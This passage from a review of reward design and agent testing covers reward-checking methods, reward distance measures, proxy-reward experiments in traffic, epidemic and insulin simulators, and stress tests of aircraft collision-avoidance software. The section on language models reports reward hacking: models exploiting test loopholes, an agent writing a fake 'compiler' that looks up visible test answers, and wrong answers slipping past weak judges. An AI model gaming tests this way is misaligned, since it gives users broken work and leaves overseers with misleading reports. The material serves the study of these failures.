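Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed penalty can do this well, because the right leniency changes as the agent's driving improves, while the true reward describes the task and should stay the same. They propose starting with a better driver, or treating the leniency as temporary shaping, in which the designers set the collision penalty low and raise it in steps to its true value.

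In the invented example, a penalty of 150 makes driving worthwhile for an agent that crashes less than once every 15 km. Once the agent averages 150 km between crashes, the designers can raise the penalty to 1,500, and they can keep raising it this way up to 10 million. The final reward is the true one, so the lower early penalties do not change which policy is best.

The reply is convincing as an account of what the true reward should be, but Knox and colleagues had not yet shown that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks. They listed this as future work.

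### What a few imagined journeys can miss

Muslimani and colleagues' alignment coefficient extends the preference check from one pair of journeys to every pair in a set. On the crash, the parked car and the safe arrival, the seven failing rewards would each score 1/3, because they rank two pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other two would score a perfect 1, although one of them favours driving with a collision every 110 metres. A ranking shows which journey is better but not by how much, so it cannot replace the risk check. The imagined trajectories of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to doing so, because people choose between different mixtures of good and bad outcomes.

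The choice of journeys matters too, as it did with the delivery robot's shifts. Suppose the invented reward pays 10 points for every kilometre driven, whether or not it brings the car nearer to the destination, and deducts 10 million for a crash. It passes both checks. But a car that circles the block for 100 km earns 1,000 points, ten times as much as a passenger's trip. To test for such a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring the suspicious journey against a version with as little changed as possible except the bad behaviour. That works once somebody has seen the car circling or thought of it. Otherwise it may take a test agent trained on the reward, or a search, to find it. (Generated traffic scenarios mostly test the trained driver.)

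A reward can look sensible and still give equal scores to taxis that passengers would not value equally. Suppose one taxi always drops its passenger halfway, and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest. If the reward is the proportion of the route covered, both average 0.5, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

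Most designers train an agent, watch it for signs of mistakes in the reward, and adjust the reward to fix them. In a survey for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners reported designing their latest reward this way. Knox and colleagues see two good reasons to change a reward after watching an agent. Designers may be adjusting shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, or they may have learned something about what they want by watching the agent. Tuning for any other reason risks overfitting the reward to one algorithm or environment, as Muslimani and colleagues warned.

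*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* measured this danger in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

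The researchers gave each number one of nine values and discarded combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They used a measure much like the alignment coefficient to compare the rankings with each other. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

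One of the most sensitive rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Its agents were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, and five of the six pairs of rankings showed little or no correlation. With only ten agents per reward, noise may explain some of the disagreement, but not the most extreme cases, which the researchers checked with up to 1,000 further runs.

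They also watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward for the same task in an hour. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. Most rewards worked when the food and water were close together, so a designer who tested an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

The most common cause was rating each situation separately. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Although each number looks sensible, the best policy turned out to be standing at the water and drinking without ever eating, which earns 0.3 at almost every step and up to 60 over a run. Adding up the rewards for the whole run, as Knox and colleagues did for the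 parked car, would probably have exposed the mistake.

The evidence that these designers overfitted their rewards is weaker. Of the 22 whose results allowed a check, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. But the average participant tried about four rewards, so a discarded reward had several chances to come out ahead. All of this evidence comes from one small grid world. Still, 97 per cent of the participants added shaping, although every algorithm they could choose could learn from the plain reward for being fed. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* recommends writing two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn it.

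### Measuring the distance from a trusted reward

Designers who have written two rewards, one for training and one that states the task, can check whether the first still matches the second. Judging the training reward by the behaviour of an agent trained on it could mislead them, because a flawed reward sometimes produces good behaviour by luck. Suppose people rank three places A, B, C from best to worst, and a reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if a barrier later blocks A, it goes to C instead of B.

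Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a way to compare the rewards directly, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Subtracting one reward from the other would not work. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the numbers but not which policy is best, and neither does one particular kind of shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

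$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back if it returns. It therefore cannot profit from going round in circles.

An invented car trip from home through a junction to a destination shows the difference between the safe and unsafe versions. The true reward is 1 for arriving. The safe version gives the junction a potential of 0.5, with no discount, so the car gains 0.5 when it reaches the junction and loses 0.5 if it returns home. The unsafe version also gives 0.5 at the junction but deducts nothing when the car returns home.

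| Move or journey | True reward | Safe shaping | Unsafe shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to junction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Junction to home | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Junction to destination | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Destination to junction | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every other move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three laps from home to junction and back | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

EPIC first converts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all versions that differ only by this safe kind of shaping:

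$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. In the example, this means taking the reward for a move, adding the average reward for moves out of the new state, then subtracting both the average for moves out of the old state and the average over all nine moves. For the move from home to the junction, the true reward gives 0 + 1/3 − 0 − 1/9 = 2/9. The safe version gives 1/2 + 0 − 1/6 − 1/9, which is also 2/9. The unsafe version gives 1/2 + 1/6 − 1/6 − 1/9 = 7/18.

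EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into the Pearson distance,

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites. The safe version matches the true reward on all nine moves, so its distance is 0. The unsafe version has a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a simple maze. Agents trained on the true reward got an average return of −5.19. A reward learned from comparisons between trajectories had an EPIC distance of about 0.07 from the true reward, and its agents did almost as well, at −5.57. Two rewards inferred from expert demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents did far worse, at −27.3 and −30.7. The distances also separated the good rewards from the bad ones when the researchers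 moved a wall in the maze.

There is a mathematical guarantee as well. Regret is how much true return the designers lose if the agent follows the best policy for the other reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that, under the true reward $R$, it is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards. $K$ is a number large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any move more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the sample. The guarantee can be very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the discount factor is 0.99 and $K$ is 10, a distance of only 0.01 still allows a regret of 160, when the largest possible regret is 200.

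If the sample leaves out a move that the agent learns to make, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee fails. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this danger. It matches the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. On moves made by an expert, who never went near that spot, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005. On a mixture of expert and random moves, the distance was about 0.4. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as bad as any reward in the experiment. Historical logs of good driving would have the same weakness as the expert's moves.

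### Using only moves that can happen

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as the car jumping straight from home to the destination. That may be harmless for a handwritten reward formula, but a reward model learns from real data, so its score for such a jump is likely to be meaningless.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random next states with ones predicted by a model of the environment. Their distance, called DARD, uses

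$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$. The last term still pairs some states that do not follow each other, but they are at least close together.

In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one fitted to numerical scores (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the first reward earned 32.8 and agents trained on the second earned 82.3, so the EPIC distances ranked the rewards in the wrong order. The DARD distances, 0.064 and 0.050, ranked them correctly, but the gap was small for such a large difference in performance. Designers should therefore be cautious about approving a reward because its distance looks low.

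Wulfe and colleagues assume that the environment will behave much the same after deployment, whereas EPIC allows for arbitrary changes. They found that DARD works poorly when all the actions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison. That could be a problem for driving, since many of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied give credit for smooth progress every tenth of a second.

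*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) took a more theoretical approach. A STARC distance also starts by removing differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies. These include safe shaping and differences in how a reward function divides reward among an action's possible results, provided the average stays the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, giving 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as giving 5 for both. The method then rescales both reward functions to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

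One way to do the first step uses a value function $V^\pi(s)$, the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows a chosen policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

Here $S'$ covers the states that the action can lead to in the actual environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. A small distance means that optimising one reward cannot do much harm by the standard of the other, and a large distance means that in the worst case it can. The bounds cover every pair of policies, not just the best ones. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret, and no one has proved a regret bound for DARD. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since in some environments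 actions make no difference and every policy does equally well. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one known environment.

In practice the advantage may be modest. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC distances can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD do, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe the improvement as marginal. They also object that estimating value functions can take about as much computation as some ways of training a policy, when direct comparison was supposed to avoid that computation.

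Their own concern is missing data. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 100 states and therefore at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one state to another. An agent that can move only one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, and a short set of logs may record fewer still. Calculating EPIC's averages properly requires rewards for most of the 10,000, and DARD is also sensitive to gaps. Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form to handle small and uneven samples. They report better results than earlier methods in settings that include the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. This makes better use of the moves in the sample, but it can't reveal a mirage that none of those moves came near.

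### When no trusted reward exists

All these distances need a reference reward that the designers trust. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, where researchers choose the true reward themselves. The most useful exception is probably a task whose goal is easy to state but hard to learn from, such as staying fed in the grid world. Designers can then measure whether a training reward that is easier to learn from is still equivalent to one that simply states the goal.

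Driving has no agreed reference reward, because different passengers and regulators would disagree about how much safety, speed, comfort and harm to other people matter. Knox and colleagues recommend their checks for learned rewards too, because the checks need only judgements that people can make with confidence, such as that staying parked is better than crashing.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest learning several rewards by different methods or from different data, then measuring the distances between them. If most of the rewards cluster together, that cluster is more likely to be right, because several methods reached a similar result. But the methods can share a mistake. Reward models that all learned from logs with no crashes might agree closely about ordinary driving and all be wrong about collisions.

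## Test agents trained in simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing

A test agent can find high-scoring behaviour that Knox and colleagues' imagined journeys leave out. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt turned this idea into a method. They trained an agent on a proxy reward alone and scored it on both the proxy and a separate true reward. They then repeated the test with more capable agents to see whether the true reward started to fall while the proxy kept rising.

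### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

The traffic simulator, Flow, mixes a few self-driving cars with simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can but slow down when they get close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the self-driving cars, based on the position and speed of those cars and their immediate neighbours. In one layout, cars join a highway from a ramp, and in another, four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

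The epidemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules on a five-stage scale. A third simulator models the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

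Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these simulators, with three kinds of error. A proxy with the wrong weights measures the right outcomes but gives them the wrong relative importance. One with the wrong concept measures something else, such as average speed when the designers care about commuting time. One with too narrow a scope measures the right outcomes only in some places or at some times, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

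| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
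| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

### Making the agents more capable

The table shows what happened when the researchers multiplied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by between 100 and 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. With four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point.

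They also varied capability in three other ways. In traffic, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer. The proxy that underweighted smooth movement looks harmless in the table, but with longer training both rewards rose for a while and then the true reward fell. Testing a reward with bigger agents can therefore miss a failure that appears with longer training.

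A simpler check, measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward, would have missed most of these faults. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs, once with an agent less than 1 per cent of the way through training and once with a trained agent. The correlation was lower for trained agents but usually still high, and true reward fell in several cases where the correlation was positive.

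### The car that never merges

In the ramp simulation, the designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down for merging cars. The average commute also got longer, because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

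Some invented numbers show how stopping a car on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and all have two kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges, everyone drives at 80 km/h and takes 90 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 90 km/h and take 80 seconds, which raises the average speed to (19 × 90 + 0) / 20 = 85.5 km/h. But if the car is still on the ramp after ten minutes, the average trip takes at least (19 × 80 + 600) / 20 = 106 seconds.

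With $n$ cars on the highway, stopping raises the average speed when

$$\frac{90n}{n+1} > 80,$$

which means more than eight cars. A test on a quiet road would have found nothing wrong, however capable the agent.

The epidemic result is more debatable, because many people would consider the larger networks' policy the better one. The proxy reward included health and the economy but not politics. Larger networks tightened the rules early, before intensive care filled up, which kept both hospital use and restrictions low on average. They scored lower on the true reward because the public may resist strict rules while hospitals look quiet.

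In the insulin task, the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used so much more insulin that the total bill rose. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks must have used more than that for each visit they prevented.

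### Why small agents can mislead

A company that can afford only small test agents might plot their results and extend the line to the agent it plans to release. In the invented ramp example, that line would have given little warning. Merging earns a proxy reward of 80 and stopping earns 85.5. An agent that narrowly fails to discover stopping merges like all the smaller ones, but a slightly better agent stops and leaves its passengers on the ramp. Whenever two behaviours earn similar proxy reward and very different true reward, a small gain in skill can do a lot of damage while the proxy reward rises.

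Half-trained agents pose the same problem as small ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that if a capability can appear after slightly more training, tests of intermediate versions offer limited assurance about the final model. It adds that behaviour may change suddenly even when the mechanisms inside the model developed gradually.

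Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding results. The detector ran the unknown agent and compared, at regular intervals, the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action. One of the measures was the Hellinger distance, which for a choice between separate actions is

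$$H=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2,$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the two probabilities of action $a$. Suppose the trusted policy would tighten the epidemic rules with probability 0.2, keep them with 0.6 and relax them with 0.2, while the unknown agent's probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The distance is about 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector then takes either the average distance over the run or the range from smallest to largest.

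Each percentage below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Agents (bad ones) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, narrow scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
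| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither version worked everywhere, and a designer would not know in advance which to use. The samples are also tiny. The first row is based on 21 pairs, from seven bad agents and three good ones. One of the researchers labelled the agents and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. This kind of detector also has trouble telling improvement from bad behaviour, since an agent that has found a better way to drive differs from the trusted policy too.

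### Repairing the reward after the test

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates the repair of faulty rewards in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and in the tomato-watering gridworld, so designers don't have to correct them by trial and error. The method keeps the designers' proxy reward $R_0$ and learns a correction $g$, and the agent trains on $R_0+g$.

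Each round starts by training an agent on the current reward. The method collects $k$ runs from this agent and $k$ from a reference policy, such as one that imitates what governments did during the pandemic. It pairs every run from one with every run from the other and asks which of each pair is better, which gives $k^2$ answers. Then it fits $g$ to all the answers so far by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

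where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run. The first term measures how badly the corrected reward fits the answers. The second discourages changes where the original proxy already agreed with the answer. Where the proxy disagreed, the third discourages any change to the better run, so the fit mostly has to lower the reward of the worse one.

Lowering the worse run's reward can produce a better agent than raising the better run's. In another invented ramp example, the proxy gives 10 for stopping, 8 for merging smoothly and 5 for merging abruptly. The agent stops, the reference policy merges abruptly, and people prefer the abrupt merge. Raising the abrupt merge to 11 would fit that preference, but the next agent would only copy the reference policy. Lowering the stop to 4 would fit it equally well, and the next agent would merge smoothly. The repair could still stall if the proxy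 underrated the smooth merge and overrated a mediocre alternative. The next agent would then choose the mediocre one. People would prefer that to the abrupt merge, and the proxy would already give it a higher reward, so the comparison would not lead to another correction.

The experiments used 361 comparisons per round for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic. A program generated all the answers from the true reward, with some random error, because expert labels would have cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a single epidemic round would take a person 104 hours.

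With that much feedback, agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The researchers ran the method nine times per task against four others that learn from comparisons. It did significantly better than all four in at least one round of every task except traffic, where it roughly matched learning a reward from scratch. In the gridworld, the reward function learned from scratch after 1,800 comparisons gave the robot reward for being on any square with a tomato, so the robot stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry.

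New agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards did as well or better in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but in the insulin task their performance eventually got worse. Developers therefore need to test a repaired reward on agents trained for at least as long as the one they will release. The method also needs a reasonable proxy reward to start from. When the researchers replaced the gridworld proxy with a random neural network, the repair did not reach near-optimal performance.

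### Do language models change suddenly too?

The split between the two rewards also appears in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted the old safety gridworlds for these models and found that training raised the visible reward while hidden safety performance stalled or fell. It is less clear whether the split appears suddenly as models grow.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole accepted an object programmed to count as equal to anything. The true score was measured with a complete set of tests. For their main model, it peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training, then fell to 0.12 as the score on the incomplete set rose to 0.86. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion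 parameters exploited the tests in 8 per cent of its answers, one with 7 billion in 48 per cent, and one with 14 billion in 65 per cent.

Three model sizes are too few to show the threshold-like pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe, and a steady increase fits the figures just as well. The rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points per doubling from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 17 points in the next doubling.

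Their evidence on timing within a run is more useful. At intervals during training, they asked the model about a fixed set of solutions: whether each was correct, whether weak tests would accept it, and how it might slip through. The model became good at answering these questions about 40 steps before it began exploiting the tests regularly. A designer who watched only its behaviour would have missed the warning. (*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the start of hacking before a run begins.)

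Other studies find that more capable models hack less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. Gaps were larger on bigger programs, reaching 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

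A gap can appear even when the agent did not exploit the tests. One agent plainly exploited them by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, but a weak model may simply fail to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues also used models that were already trained, while Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the flawed reward.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports that possibility. When it made tasks harder to complete honestly but left the loopholes unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from no exploits to rates of 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. Those increases are too small to mean much individually, but the rate did not fall for any of the 13 models.

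An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests a reason. The researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, and two small models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. Greater capability makes exploits easier to find, but it also makes it easier to earn reward honestly. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the task is, so designers should test with harder tasks as well as stronger agents.

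The quality of the grader also affects reward hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with other language models as judges. A judge with 7 billion parameters eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers, while a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted nearly all of them. In this small study, the judge's quality explained the depth of the hacking better than the capability gap between judge and model did.

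*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about the effect of size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It does cite one comparison within a model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a benchmark in 0.6 per cent of cases and a version with extra reinforcement learning did so in 13.9 per cent. The evidence for sudden change with size therefore still comes mainly from the 2022 simulators.

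### When designers have no true reward

Testing an agent against its true reward can be practical even when training on that reward would be too slow or expensive, because training needs a score for every run the agent makes and a test needs far fewer. Pan and colleagues averaged between 5 and 32 runs per agent to estimate true reward for their detectors, and a panel of drivers or doctors could judge that many. In programming, hidden tests like those in *SpecBench* can serve as the true reward, provided they cover what the user wants.

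Training test agents can show that two rewards diverge, but people who disagree about the objective still have to decide which one matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reversed the two rewards of the 2022 insulin task, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward.

### Harms that the simulator leaves out

A simulator contains only the harms that its builders modelled. If the human drivers in a traffic simulator never lose their temper or swerve round a stopped car, no test agent can reveal that a reward provokes them to. The scoring has the same limit. Had Pan and colleagues left political cost out of the true reward as well as the proxy, the early epidemic restrictions would have looked like a complete success. (Some simulated economies go further and let the simulated people learn.)

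The agent may also exploit errors in the simulator. In one Riverraid task, the proxy reward favored staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they scored well without flying. Because a real aircraft has no such bug, the exploit is a false alarm about the reward. It can also hide real faults, because an agent that scores well by using the bug has little incentive to try anything else.

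Designers can fix a bug like this and run the test again. They can often confirm a fault in the reward without trusting the simulator. For example, blocking the ramp raises average speed on any highway where enough drivers speed up when nobody merges. A pass is harder to confirm, because it depends on the simulator being right about everything the agent tried. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the simulator behind the insulin task, which is reassuring about ordinary treatment. But a test agent may try doses that no doctor would give, and the simulator's predictions for those doses may have little evidence behind them.

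## Searching simulations for rare failures of a trained agent

A trained agent can behave well in thousands of simulated runs and still fail in a situation that almost never comes up. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches 95 per cent at about $3/p$ runs. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run.

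In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95 per cent confident that its car was worth releasing, the company would need about 300 million miles of test driving without an accident. Searching for dangerous situations, instead of waiting for them to arise, can avoid most of this testing.

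### Estimating a failure rate from a biased search

An agent fails more often in a search than it would in ordinary use, because the search picks hard cases. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If scenario $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the real world and the search produces it with probability $q(x)$, the estimated failure rate after $n$ runs is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

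where $C_i$ is 1 if the agent failed in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a scenario that always makes the agent fail has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000, and the search produces it in 1 per cent of runs. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001. In 10,000 runs there are about 100 failures, whose weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Random testing with the same number of runs would probably have found none.

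The estimate can be badly wrong if the search rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose the agent has another weakness that causes a failure with a natural probability of 1 in 50,000, but the search produces that failure only once in a million runs. In 99 out of 100 tests of this size, the failure will not appear, and the tester will report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is three times as high. In the remaining test, a single occurrence with a weight of 20 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 500.

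*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three goals for a search: finding any failure (called falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is the easiest, but according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), it tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

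### Adaptive stress testing of aircraft software

Large airliners carry software that detects approaching aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) searched for simulated encounters in which ACAS X failed. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

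Their method trains a second learner to make the system fail. At each step $t$ the learner chooses a disturbance $x_t$, which in this case was how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A statistical model based on radar records gives the probability of each disturbance in the current state $s_t$. The aim is to find the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

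The learner's own reward turns this aim into numbers:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The miss distance shows the learner whether it is getting closer to a collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failures the highest return goes to the most likely one. For example, one manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001 followed by four with a probability of 0.5 is about six times as likely as five manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each.

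This reward is a proxy too, and it works only if the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty is large enough. Suppose the bonus is 0 and the miss penalty is the distance in hundreds of feet. A collision whose log-probabilities add up to −30 scores −30, but a 600-foot miss whose log-probabilities add up to −20 scores −26, so the learner would choose the miss.

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set, so they had the learner choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same flight, the learner could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it, then try new ones. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its attempts on the sequences that have scored best but keeps trying neglected ones.

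The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so a pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received the same instruction to climb and stayed level with each other as they converged. The software coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

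The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a collision, and the learner then looked for the worst thing the pilots might plausibly do, so the 18 per cent does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The other 82 encounters may also be unsafe, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

The researchers also looked for failures that one system had and the other avoided. The learner ran both systems in parallel with the same seeds, and earned reward for a collision in one simulator and a wide miss in the other. Out of 2,700 encounters, it found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. A separate search of the same size found 22 in which only TCAS failed. This fits the results of much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS. Some of ACAS X's remaining failures reflect a trade-off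 in alerting pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

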